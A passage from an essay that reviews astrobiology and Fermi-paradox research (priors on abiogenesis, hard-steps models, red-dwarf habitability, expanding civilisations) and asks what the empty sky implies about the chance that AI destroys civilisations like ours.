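Verendel and Häggström don't separate AI from other causes, but their analysis shows how much the effect of the silence depends on our prior beliefs. In their model, each of N planets has probability r·s·q of producing a civilisation visible throughout the observable universe, where r and s are the chances of getting through the two early stages and q is the chance of going on from there to become visible. To account for the silence, they multiply the prior weight of each combination of r, s and q by (1 − r·s·q)^N. They then use the expected value of q as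 a guide to humanity's prospects.

They point out a serious fault in their uniform prior. Life might depend on the chance assembly of one long RNA molecule, which could make r smaller than 10^−50. The uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of only 10^−50, which effectively rules it out in advance. We also can't defend the uniform prior as the neutral choice because, as Lacki (2016) notes in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, a prior that is flat in some quantity is not flat in its logarithm.

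Verendel and Häggström therefore also try the log-uniform prior, cut off at 10^−100. They try a version in which r, s and q are identical because some universes may be generally good at producing complexity and others generally sterile. They present their results as graphs. The table gives a separate calculation of the expected value of q in their model, for 10^22 planets.

| Prior on r, s and q | Before looking | After the silence | After also finding primitive life |
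|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 50% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| Identical, log-uniform | 0.43% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 40 million |

Under the uniform prior, an empty sky is very surprising, and observing one cuts the expected value of q by more than 90%. Under the independent log-uniform prior, it barely changes that value, because the probability of an empty sky was already 99.8%. Finding a civilisation at our own level would be far worse news than finding microbes, and under the uniform prior it would reduce the expected value of q to about 10^−19.

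In the last row, the discovery raises the expected value of q about a hundredfold, but the silence has already made that value tiny. Three equal numbers whose product is at most about 10^−22 can each be at most about one in twenty million. Adopting this prior to avoid Hanson and Bostrom's pessimism therefore leads to a much bleaker forecast. In an appendix, Verendel and Häggström show that the discovery still raises the expected value of q if we mix in a small share of the uniform prior, so this result doesn't depend on treating unequal values as impossible.

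These results all concern q, and we again need x_AI and x_S to get from q to d. If q were 0.02, and destructive AIs expanded half the time while nobody else ever did, d would be 0.04. With the same q, d would be 0.96 if survivors expanded half the time and destructive AIs never did. A low q makes space settlement unlikely in either case, but it is consistent with AI destroying almost nobody or almost everybody.

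### Does the average apply to us?

Even if we knew d, it would only be the average risk across human-stage civilisations, and we want to know our own. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) connects the two in the simplest way. If we know what fraction of civilisations survive the early threats to their existence, that fraction is our own chance of surviving them. If we don't know the fraction, we average over its possible values, as we did to get the 13% in the worked example.

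How much we can learn from other civilisations depends on why their fates are uncertain. Two people could both put the risk from AI at 50%, but for different reasons. One might think each civilisation's fate is like a separate toss of a fair coin, so that d is certainly 0.5. The other might think a single technical fact makes powerful AI either fatal to every civilisation or harmless to all of them, so that d is either 0 or 1. Gerig and colleagues consider a similar case, in which all civilisations share one fate.

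With M = 10, x_AI = 0.5 and x_S = 0.1, an empty sky leaves the first person's estimate at 50%, because someone who is certain of d can't learn anything about it. The second person's estimate falls to about 2%. Anyone who takes reassurance from the silence therefore needs to believe both that other civilisations existed and that the danger from AI has much the same causes everywhere.

Some of the causes are probably shared. If it is very hard to give any powerful AI safe goals, it should be hard on other planets too. But the risk may also depend on how many groups are racing to build AI, or how well they cooperate, and these could vary a great deal between planets. Suppose that half of our 50% risk depends on shared causes and half on local conditions that the silence gives no evidence about. In the example with M = 10, our risk would then fall to about 32%, compared with 13% if all the causes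 were shared. If we were also unsure of M, as before, it would fall only to about 48%.

A low d would also not reassure us if we had good evidence that our own civilisation was unusually careless, just as a low death rate does not reassure a patient who carries the fatal gene. We can't tell from an empty sky whether we are careless, because the probability of an empty sky depends only on the average across civilisations.

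Olson and Ord similarly restrict their conclusion when they apply their estimates of q to human survival. They split q into the probabilities of getting past several independent obstacles, and extend their conclusion to an obstacle only if every human-stage civilisation has to face it. In one version, q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding after survival. This works well for a disaster that leaves nothing behind that could expand, but it doesn't fit an AI that destroys its makers and then expands, because such an AI adds to q while reducing the chance of survival.

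The danger may come from many causes rather than one main one. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that anything like a Great Filter would lie in the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe, not in a single unknown principle. Even strong evidence that most civilisations fail after reaching our stage would then reveal little about AI in particular. Gerig and colleagues show how quickly separate threats reduce the chance of survival. If we know so little about each threat that any survival rate is equally likely, our chance of surviving each one is 50% on average. The chance of surviving all of five such threats is about 3%, even though the chance of surviving AI, if it were one of the five, would still be 50%.

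## Does anyone know how likely life and intelligence are?

An empty sky is evidence about d only if M is not far below one. M is the number of suitable planets in the region we can survey, times the probability that life begins on such a planet, times the probability that this life produces a human-stage civilisation. Astronomers can estimate the number of planets to within a few factors of ten, but nobody can estimate either probability that closely. If there are 10^22 suitable planets and one in a million produces a civilisation, M is 10^16. If only one in 10^40 does, M is 10^−18 and we are almost certainly alone.

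The main objection to the reassuring argument is that we have no good reason to rule out the second figure.

### Why best guesses mislead

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* uses a simple example to show why people so often conclude that M is large. In the example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10^−44. But when Sandberg and his co-authors drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws.

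Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations. In the second, a few draws in which most factors are large give as many as 51,200 civilisations and pull the average up. The median draw gives only about nine, and about a quarter of the draws give an expected number below one.

Published estimates of the number of civilisations we could now detect in the Galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and his co-authors repeatedly drew a published value at random for each factor of the Drake equation and multiplied the values together. The results had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below one and 10% were below 10^−10, low enough to make us probably alone in the observable universe. These estimates therefore leave a fair chance of an empty galaxy, even though they came from people who mostly expected other civilisations to exist.

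### How uncertain is the origin of life?

Sandberg and his co-authors thought the published guesses about abiogenesis were much too confident. They treated it as an event that happens at a constant rate λ in each unit of volume and time. If a planet has a volume V of suitable chemicals for a time t, the probability that life begins there is

f_l = 1 − exp(−λVt).

The time could be as short as ten million years, if life needs some rare geological upheaval, or as long as ten billion. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the reactions might happen in much of an ocean or only in a thin warm film with unusual concentrations of the right molecules.

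The rate is far more uncertain. A moderately large protein folding by random trial would take more than 10^200 times the present age of the universe to reach its working shape. Real proteins fold quickly, but only because evolution has favoured those that do. Before evolution began, there may or may not have been some other chemical shortcut. The paper therefore puts the uncertainty about abiogenesis at 200 orders of magnitude or more.

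"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" represents this uncertainty with a bell curve over the power of ten of λVt, the expected number of times life begins on a suitable planet. The curve is centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Nearly half of the probability then falls where life is almost certain to begin on a suitable planet. But about a third falls where the chance is below one in 10^22, so low that we should expect less than one living planet in the whole observable universe.

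With narrower ranges for the other factors, the average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The expected number has a 52% probability of being below one and a 38% probability of being below 10^−10. These figures count civilisations detectable at one time, whereas M counts all that have arisen, so M will be larger. This matters little here, because the probability of a number below 10^−10 is still 32% if every factor except abiogenesis takes its most optimistic published value. The probability that there is practically nobody else to see, called w earlier, is therefore about one in three, which limits the evidence for a small d to a factor of about three.

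### Which factor should the silence change?

Sandberg and his co-authors also calculated how several kinds of silence should change these probabilities. L is again how long a civilisation stays detectable.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median f_l | Median L in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
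| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^−6 | 450,000 |
| No converted galaxy among 100,000 | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^−19 | 900,000 |
| No settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 million |

The median of f_l falls by a factor of up to 10^37, while the median of L never falls by much more than half. Evidence that a product is small mostly changes our estimate of the factor we were least sure about. Similarly, if a parcel is late, and the drive takes two or three hours but the warehouse may take anything from an hour to a month, the delay was probably at the warehouse.

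This is why the paper places the improbable step in our past and finds no reason for pessimism in the silence, but the result depends on which steps the model treated as most uncertain to begin with. The model allows the share of civilisations that become detectable to vary only between 1% and 100%, so the silence could never lower that share to one in 10^20. The paper notes that its conclusion could change if this share were radically uncertain, or if our uncertainty about the past steps spanned less than seven orders of magnitude.

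Still, it seems right to be more uncertain about abiogenesis. A chemical obstacle could be the same on every planet, whereas civilisations may differ greatly in their biology, politics and history.

### Is the prior too wide?

This result depends heavily on the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which is a judgement. With the same centre, reducing the standard deviation to 20 lowers the probability that life begins on fewer than one planet in 10^22 from about a third to 14%, and reducing it to 10 lowers the probability to 1.4%. But the centre is high, since few chemists could defend one origin per planet as a middling guess. If we move it to one in ten billion and keep the standard deviation at 10, the probability rises back to about 12%.

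Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, objects to a related habit, the use of log-uniform priors for the rate of abiogenesis. Such a prior needs a lowest possible rate, nobody knows what that should be, and the answer changes with the choice. He prefers a prior on the fraction f of Earth-like histories in which life begins, with a density proportional to

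1/√(f(1 − f)).

This prior concentrates probability near zero and near one, favours neither optimists nor pessimists, and needs no arbitrary limits. But it gives a probability of only about 6 in a trillion that f is below one in 10^22. Like the uniform prior that Verendel and Häggström criticised, it looks neutral but implies an extremely strong claim about chemistry. The bell curve is rough, but it is at least based on ways in which the chemistry could be hard.

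Sandberg and his co-authors also treat the factors as independent, an assumption that Verendel and Häggström showed can affect the result. They tested two possible links between the factors, the spread of life between planets and sterilisation by gamma-ray bursts, and found a modest effect.

### Why our own planet says so little

We know of one inhabited planet, and it was bound to be ours. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work out what that one case should tell an observer called Alice. Their universe has N suitable sites. Life begins at each with probability θ, and goes on to produce observers with probability φ. They take Alice's evidence to be that she exists and that, out of all the observers there are, hers is the evidence under consideration. The probability of this evidence is proportional to

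1 − (1 − θφ)^N,

which is just the probability that somebody exists somewhere.

If N is 10^22 and one site in ten produces observers, this probability is practically 100%. If one site in 10^22 does, it is 63%. Our existence therefore favours the first possibility over the second by a factor of only 1.6, although they differ by 21 orders of magnitude. The evidence counts heavily only against values of θφ well below 1/N. And N includes sites far outside the region we can survey, so in a large enough universe M could be tiny without making it surprising that we exist. (A follower of SIA would reject this treatment and favour a large M.)

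### Does life's early start show that it begins easily?

Signs of life appear within the first few hundred million years after the Earth became habitable, but this may not show that abiogenesis is easy. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have observers. Similarly, everyone who finishes a marathon just before the cut-off will have reached halfway in reasonable time, even if most of the runners did not.

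Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculate how strongly life's early start favours fast abiogenesis over slow. In their optimistic case, life had appeared within 0.2 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, and could have appeared at any time in the first 3 billion and still left time for us to evolve. If abiogenesis is slow, one lucky event is about equally likely to fall anywhere in those 3 billion years, so the chance that it falls in the first 0.2 billion is one in 15. If abiogenesis is fast, the chance is close to one, so the odds favour fast by 15 to 1. But if evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years, life had to begin within the first 0.9 billion, and if it had appeared by 0.8 billion, as a cautious reading of the fossils suggests, the odds fall to 1.1 to 1.

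These odds don't depend on how slow the slow alternative is. Whether life typically takes a hundred billion years or 10^40 years to arise on a planet, it would need luck to have arisen by now, and the timing in the lucky cases would look alike. We therefore can't tell from life's early start on Earth whether life is merely rare or so rare that we are alone. An earlier analysis by Lineweaver and Davis found strong evidence that life is common, but Spiegel and Turner traced that result almost entirely to a hidden uniform prior. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, also concluded that abiogenesis might have happened only once in the history of the universe.

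Spiegel and Turner had to pick a value for how long evolution takes. Kipping instead treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as a second unknown. In the case least favourable to fast abiogenesis, where intelligence evolves slowly, he finds that the odds of fast over slow abiogenesis are about T/(2t), where T is how long the Earth stays habitable for creatures like us and t is the time by which life had appeared. If life and intelligence both need luck, two lucky events have to fall within T, and the chance that the earlier one falls within the first t is about 2t/T.

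*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) repeats the calculation with a new date for the last common ancestor of all living things. A study of gene duplications had put that ancestor at 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed.

| Analysis | Life present after (billion years) | What it takes as given | Odds for fast abiogenesis |
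|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and Turner, cautious | 0.8 | Evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years | 1.1 to 1 |
| Spiegel and Turner, optimistic | 0.2 | Evolution needs at least 1 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| Kipping, microfossils | 0.94 | Intelligence is slow but arises within 5.3 billion years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Kipping, disputed carbon traces | 0.30 | The same | 8.7 to 1 |
| Kipping, last common ancestor | 0.20 | The same | 13 to 1 |

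The last figure is above 10 to 1, which statisticians conventionally call strong evidence, though its margin of error runs from about 10 to 18. Kipping shows that the odds stay at 10 or above however long the biosphere has left, and even if an unknown civilisation had already arisen in the Cambrian. He cautions that the date may turn out to be wrong, and that the result concerns planets like the early Earth, which could themselves be very rare.

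The analyses also differ in which facts they use as evidence and which they take as given. Brewer and colleagues show that two seemingly conflicting likelihoods are parts of one formula. Brewer's earlier version takes the present date as given and uses only the date life began as evidence, while Kipping's uses both dates. If life began after 0.5 billion years in a window of 10 billion, Brewer's version favours the best-fitting fast rate over very slow rates by about 3 to 1, and a simplified form of Kipping's does so by about 7 to 1. Both are correct answers to different questions, and neither rules out very slow abiogenesis.

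### The hard-steps model

Kipping's model treats the path from the first life to intelligence as a single step. If that path required several difficult steps, life's early start would be weaker evidence than his odds suggest.

The idea that intelligence required several unlikely evolutionary steps comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who in 1983 noticed a coincidence that *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* restates. Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about one billion more. Biology and the ageing of stars have little to do with each other, so there is no obvious reason for the time intelligence took to evolve to be so close to the time available. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than a star ages, it should have appeared here long ago. But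 if it usually takes much longer, then on the few planets where it appears in time, it will tend to appear late.

Carter's model breaks evolution into hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Let a_1 be the expected wait for the first. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − exp(−t/a_1), which is very nearly t/a_1 when t is much smaller than a_1. For two steps, the first has to happen at some time s, with probability ds/a_1 in each short interval ds, and the second in the remaining t − s, with probability (t − s)/a_2. Adding these up over all values of s from 0 to t gives t²/(2·a_1·a_2). Repeating the argument for n steps gives

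P(all n steps by time t) ≈ t^n / (n!·a_1·a_2·…·a_n).

The chance that a planet produces intelligence grows as t to the power n, where t is how long the planet stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps. With five hard steps, doubling the habitable time makes the chance 32 times as large.

On the rare planets where all n hard steps happen in time, the steps fall at random through the habitable period, and the average gap between them is T/(n + 1), where T is the length of that period. The gaps don't depend on how hard each step was, so a step with an expected wait of 10^12 years takes about as long on these planets as one with an expected wait of 10^20 years. If T is 5.3 billion years and 0.9 billion remain, the remaining time is about a sixth of T. Treating it as one gap fits five hard steps. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that published estimates tend to fall between four and six.

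If there are n later hard steps instead of one, Kipping's T/(2t) becomes roughly T/((n + 1)t). With four steps, his 13 to 1 falls to about 5 to 1. His figure is the lowest for any speed at which intelligence might evolve, but only in a model that treats its evolution as one step.

Even if the model is right, it hardly constrains M. Suppose there are five hard steps and 10^22 planets, each habitable for five billion years. If each step has an expected wait of 50 billion years, M is about 8 × 10^14. If the expected wait is 50 trillion years, M is about 0.8. The dates of the steps would look the same in both cases.

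In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues extended Carter's reasoning from the late arrival of intelligence to other transitions, such as the origins of complex cells and of sexual reproduction. They found that the expected waiting times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The timing of the transitions can support the claim that the waits exceed the Earth's lifetime. But it can't distinguish a wait a hundred times that long from one a trillion times that long, so the estimate of how far they exceed it must rest largely on the prior.

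### Were the steps hard, or only late?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* disputes the model's basic assumptions. Carter assumed that evolution proceeds independently of the Sun and set aside the possibility that the environment delayed us. If large animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and oxygen takes billions of years to build up, then intelligence had to evolve late on Earth even if each biological step was easy once conditions allowed it, and its lateness doesn't suggest that we were lucky. The paper proposes that creatures like humans were a more predictable result of evolution than Carter thought, though not that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable, and recommends that earth and life scientists test the model more thoroughly.

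This is a good reason not to infer hard steps from timing alone, but it doesn't show that the steps were easy. On almost all planets, the environmental delay might last too long for intelligence to evolve. Using only the dates, Kipping gets odds of just 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, which leaves the question nearly open.

Life's early start on Earth is the best evidence against the wide uncertainty in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. If we began with a one in three chance that abiogenesis is astronomically rare, odds of 13 to 1 in favour of rapid abiogenesis would reduce it to about 4%, and odds of 5 to 1 to about 9%. But the lower odds apply when there are several later hard steps, and those could make civilisations rare however easily life begins. If the later steps are easy too, M is enormous, and an empty sky all but rules that out unless q is tiny. For example, if M is 10^20 and one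 civilisation in a million expands visibly, the probability of an empty sky is exp(−10^14). That would far outweigh odds of 13 to 1, so we would have to go back to slow abiogenesis or doubt some other assumption.

### Can chemistry answer the question?

An estimate based on chemistry wouldn't depend on the timing of events on one planet. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) attempts such an estimate using information theory. It divides the information needed to specify a working protocell, a very simple precursor of the cell, by the roughly 500 million years available on the early Earth. If a protocell took a billion bits to specify, for instance, chemistry would have to gain and keep two bits a year. The paper then compares the required rate with the rate at which prebiotic chemistry could supply information, allowing for some errors in assembly. The spontaneous origin of life remains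 plausible if the supply exceeds the requirement.

The calculation averages over the whole period, but real molecules may be unstable, misaligned or unable to fit together, and nothing repairs them before life exists. A single bad season could erase a long run of gains. Passing this test would show that the information budget does not rule out life, but we still would not know whether life begins on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^30, which we need to know to estimate M.

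### What happens to the argument about AI?

We can now repeat the worked example with a log-uniform prior on M that reaches down to 10^−30. As before, x_AI is 0.5, x_S is 0.1, and d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, so q is 0.14 or 0.46. The prior's upper limit hardly matters as long as it is above about 100, because the silence rules out such large values of M under either value of d.

The probability of an empty sky is still exp(−M·q) for each value of M, and averaging it over the prior works almost like a cut-off. If d is 0.1, the silence in effect removes values of M above about 4. If d is 0.9, it removes those above about 1.2. That leaves 30.6 orders of magnitude in the first case and 30.1 in the second, so the probability that d is 0.9 becomes

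30.1/(30.1 + 30.6) ≈ 49.6%.

It was 50% before we looked at the sky. When we were sure that M was 10, the same observation reduced it to 4%.

Kipping's complaint about arbitrary limits applies to this prior too, since biology gives no reason to choose 10^−30 as the lower limit. But the answer is not very sensitive to that choice. The probability that d is 0.9 is 48.8% with a lower limit of 10^−10 and 46% with 10^−3. The silence becomes substantial evidence only if we can rule out nearly all values of M below one. With a lower limit of one, the probability falls to 29%.

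### What would a second origin of life change?

Spiegel and Turner point out that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but our galaxy didn't need to have life on any other planet. Finding life that began independently of ours would therefore avoid the selection effect that weakens the evidence from Earth. The probability of life on a planet like Mars might be nearly one if life begins easily, but one in a million if it doesn't. Finding life there would then favour an easy origin by almost a million to one, which is far stronger evidence than odds of 13 to 1. Microbes on Mars would have to be clearly unrelated to us, since rocks can carry life between neighbouring planets. A second origin of life on Earth would be equally good evidence.

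Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, compared older fossils, laboratory experiments and a survey of planets around other stars as ways to learn the rate at which life begins. Once the earliest known fossils are old enough, finding older ones may add almost nothing. The survey looks like the most direct way to measure the rate, but a success in the laboratory could show that chemistry can produce life.

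A survey that found nothing would help much less than one that found something. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if a large space telescope examined about 60 suitable planets without finding signs of life, we could be 95% confident that no more than one in twenty such planets has it. But even if one in a hundred were inhabited, the survey would have about a 55% chance of finding nothing, so a negative result would barely help us distinguish that rate from one in 10^30.

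Even a clear discovery of microbes would leave the later steps uncertain. It would raise our estimate of M and so make the silence more informative about q, but M might still be far below one if complex cells or intelligence are rare enough. The ruins of another civilisation at about our stage would be much stronger evidence, because they would bear on all of the early steps and might show whether AI had destroyed that civilisation.

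## Is humanity early, and what would explain it?

Even if civilisations are common over the whole history of the universe, the sky could look empty today because most of them have yet to arise. This is one thing people mean when they call humanity early, but they may also mean something else. The claim could be that

- we are early among all the civilisations that will ever arise,
- the Earth formed early compared with the planets that exist today, or
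- we are the first civilisation in our Galaxy.

The Earth is younger than most similar planets that exist today. We could still be early among all the civilisations that will ever exist, and we could be first in the Galaxy without being early in any wider sense.

### Older planets, and planets still to come

In *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, Behroozi and Peeples (2015) combined the histories of galaxies with planet counts from the Kepler space telescope. They called a planet Earth-like if its radius and the length of its year were within a factor of about 2.7 of the Earth's, a range that includes Mars and Venus, and they counted only planets around stars fairly similar to the Sun. By this definition, the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets, give or take a factor of ten, and about 80% of them are older than the Earth.

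They also estimated that only 8% of the gas in and around galaxies had turned into stars when the Earth formed. If the rest keeps cooling and forming stars, the Earth will be older than at least 92% of the Earth-like planets that will ever exist.

Both figures can be right because they are based on different sets of planets. Suppose the universe will eventually make 100 Earth-like planets and has made ten so far, and ours was the ninth. Then we are late among the planets that exist now, since eight of the ten are older than ours, but early among all that will ever exist, since only eight of the 100 are older.

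Behroozi and Peeples point out that the 80% figure also depends on how quickly we evolved. A species that took a hundred billion years to invent the telescope would see a great many planets younger than its own and conclude that its planet had formed early. We took 4.6 billion years, and the Milky Way takes about 20 billion years to double its number of stars, so few planets have formed since ours did.

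The 92% figure is a shaky forecast. Most of the later planets would form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now, from gas that has not yet fallen into galaxies. For the Milky Way and Andromeda, which will merge, the figure is only 61%. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) estimates that about a quarter of the eventual density of stars was already in place when the Sun formed, and describes the Sun as only a slight "early adopter". By that estimate, the Sun formed earlier than about three quarters of stars, which hardly needs an explanation.

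Behroozi and Peeples used their 92% to argue that we are probably not the only civilisation the universe will ever have. Suppose that N civilisations arise in total, on randomly chosen Earth-like planets, and that ours has the oldest planet. The probability of finding the first of them so near the start is proportional to

N × 0.92^(N−1),

because any of the N could be the early one and the other N − 1 must all come later. This is largest when N is about 12, where it is 4.8 times as large as when N is one. With a log-uniform prior on N, they get at most an 8% chance that we are the only civilisation there will ever be. But odds of 4.8 to 1 are modest, and if the share still to come is 75% instead of 92%, the odds never exceed 1.7 to 1. Somebody who already had good reason to think civilisations extremely rare could accept this calculation and barely change their mind.

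The ages of planets also make it harder to believe that we are first in a Galaxy with many civilisations. If one other civilisation arises on a random Earth-like planet in today's Milky Way, and takes as long to develop as we did, the chance that we came first is only 20%. With five others, it is about one in 3,000. If only one planet in a trillion ever produces a civilisation, we are almost certainly alone in the Galaxy, and therefore first. The best reason to think we are first is therefore that civilisations may be rare, as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argued, rather than that our planet formed early.

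### Why don't we live around a red dwarf?

We look much earlier if we count planets around red dwarfs. These small, cool stars make up about three-quarters of all stars, and the smallest can burn for ten trillion years, a thousand times as long as the Sun.

*Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time* (Loeb, Batista and Sloan, 2016) calculates how the chance of life is spread over the lifetime of the universe, assuming that life is equally likely on every habitable planet. If stars of all masses can support life, the chance peaks about ten trillion years from now, and our date falls within the earliest 0.1%. If only stars close to the Sun's mass can support life, the peak is now. The timing of the peak is very sensitive to the minimum mass, since including stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass moves it a hundred times further into the future.

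Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star instead of a red star?*, weighted each type of star by how common it is and by the width of its habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water. The zone is about six times as wide around a Sun-like star as around a red dwarf. By this estimate, Sun-like stars should have 29% of today's observers although they are only 7% of stars, so our position is unremarkable. When the calculation also includes how long each type of star lasts, red dwarfs should have 99% of all observers, past and future, and Sun-like stars about one in 1,800.

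Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe our position as roughly a one-in-a-hundred fluke, about as unusual as having red hair. But that description is based on odds of 160 to 1, which compare a single red dwarf with a single Sun-like star. Because there are eleven times as many red dwarfs, the relevant odds are about one in 1,800, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

In *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021), Kipping named the puzzle after the orange or red sun that most observers should see. In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), he simulated a million stars to test two explanations, that small stars never produce observers and that planets stop being able to produce them long before their stars die. He found that luck alone was a worse explanation by a factor of about 1,600. The second explanation could not account for the facts by itself, so he concluded that stars below about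 a third of the Sun's mass probably have no observers.

This factor of 1,600 counts against the hypothesis that observers are spread over stars of all masses for as long as those stars last, but it is much weaker evidence against intermediate possibilities. Brewer and colleagues treat the probability of our evidence as proportional to the share of observers who live where we do. If you initially thought every possible share for Sun-like stars was equally likely, learning that we live around one would raise the probability that most observers do from 50% to 75%. A share of 40% would still be plausible, though one in 1,800 would be very hard to believe. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life around red dwarfs may be uncommon and yet continue far into the future.

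### What do the planets themselves look like?

Physical conditions around red dwarfs may prevent life on their planets. To stay warm, a planet has to orbit a red dwarf so closely that one side probably always faces the star. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite climate models in which winds carry enough heat to keep the air on the dark side from freezing solid, though astronomers once expected it to freeze. A more serious problem is that young red dwarfs are unusually bright and could boil away a planet's oceans before life began. Flares could also damage its atmosphere. A planet that started with very deep oceans might keep some of its water, though, and an ozone layer could protect the surface.

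The James Webb Space Telescope can test whether such planets have any air. When a planet passes behind its star, the drop in infrared light reveals how hot its day side is. *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) explains that bare rock immediately gives off the heat it absorbs, whereas an atmosphere's winds would carry some of that heat to the night side and make the day side dimmer.

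So far, most of the planets seem to have no atmosphere. *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026) reports that the heat measurements overwhelmingly match dark rock. *JWST COMPASS Program* (2026) notes that most rocky planets around red dwarfs also show no strong signal of starlight filtered through an atmosphere. *ESCAPE* (2026), a proposal for an ultraviolet telescope, gives the stars' extreme ultraviolet radiation as the most likely reason.

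The case against red dwarfs is stronger than it was a few years ago, but it still rests mostly on planets hotter than the Earth, which are easier to measure but which nobody expected to be habitable. *Looking for TRAPPIST-1 external planets' emission in JWST archival data* (2026) tried to extend the method to the cooler outer planets of one red dwarf and could not tell bare rock from atmospheres. Webb is now spending 500 hours on a wider survey, which according to *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) should help show which of these planets keep their air.

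### Expansion as a deadline

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) think our early arrival is even stranger than most of these calculations suggest, because nearly all of them leave out the hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that stays habitable for five billion, so we should expect almost all civilisations to arise on long-lived planets, far in the future.

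They calculate that more than 99% of civilizations should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no suitable planet lasts more than 50 billion years. Even if no suitable planet lasts more than ten billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11%. Ruling out red dwarfs therefore might not be enough to explain why we are early, since many orange stars, which are a little smaller than the Sun, also live for tens of billions of years.

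These calculations assume that one civilisation has no effect on whether others arise later. Hanson and colleagues drop that assumption to explain why humanity appears early.

1. Some civilisations spread quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy.
2. No independent civilisation like ours can arise in space that they already occupy.
3. They will eventually fill the universe.
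4. So any civilisation that looks out on an empty sky must have arisen before they arrived.

Similarly, everyone who finds a popular beach empty got there early in the day, even if most people are only free in the afternoon. This explanation works whatever kind of planet life needs. By contrast, if we say red dwarfs are barren because their planets are unlike Earth, we assume that intelligence has to evolve much as it did here. It might also evolve on ocean worlds, where many of the usual objections to red dwarfs matter less.

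One of the model's three unknowns is the power with which the chance of an expanding civilisation grows over time. This power is the number of hard steps, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from Earth's history using the rule that such steps tend to be evenly spaced across the habitable period. They estimate about four steps from the 1.1 billion years that complex life has left, and about twelve from the 0.4 billion years before life appeared. They take six as a middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

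Another unknown is how often expanding civilisations arise. The paper estimates this by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin, because we might start one within the next ten million years. The estimate doesn't require that we actually start one, just as estimating a planet's gravity from how high you could jump doesn't require you to jump.

The last unknown is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the empty sky. Ignoring the growth of the universe, an expansion that began a billion light years away and moved at 90% of the speed of light would get here only about 110 million years after the first light from it. At 30%, it would be visible for 2.3 billion years before it arrived. If expansion were slow, we would probably see altered regions that appear much larger than the full Moon. Fast expansion would explain why we see none, because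 most places from which such a region would be visible would already have been overrun. They conclude that expanding civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, expanding civilisations already occupy 40% to 50% of the universe. Our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years, and each civilisation will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

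The model is impressively simple, but its results depend on humanity's early arrival being very surprising. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* suggests that changes in the Earth's environment delayed our evolution, in which case there may have been far fewer than six hard steps. Kipping notes that most geological estimates give planets only about five to ten billion years to produce observers. With few hard steps and such limited time, our date would be only mildly surprising, and we wouldn't need half the universe to be occupied to explain it.

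### Would quiet civilisations be rare too?

The paper's title further claims that if expanding civilisations explain our early date, quiet ones must also be rare. A quiet civilisation is one that does not spread, does not last or does not visibly change its surroundings. The number of quiet civilisations for each expanding one, R, is roughly 1/q when q is small.

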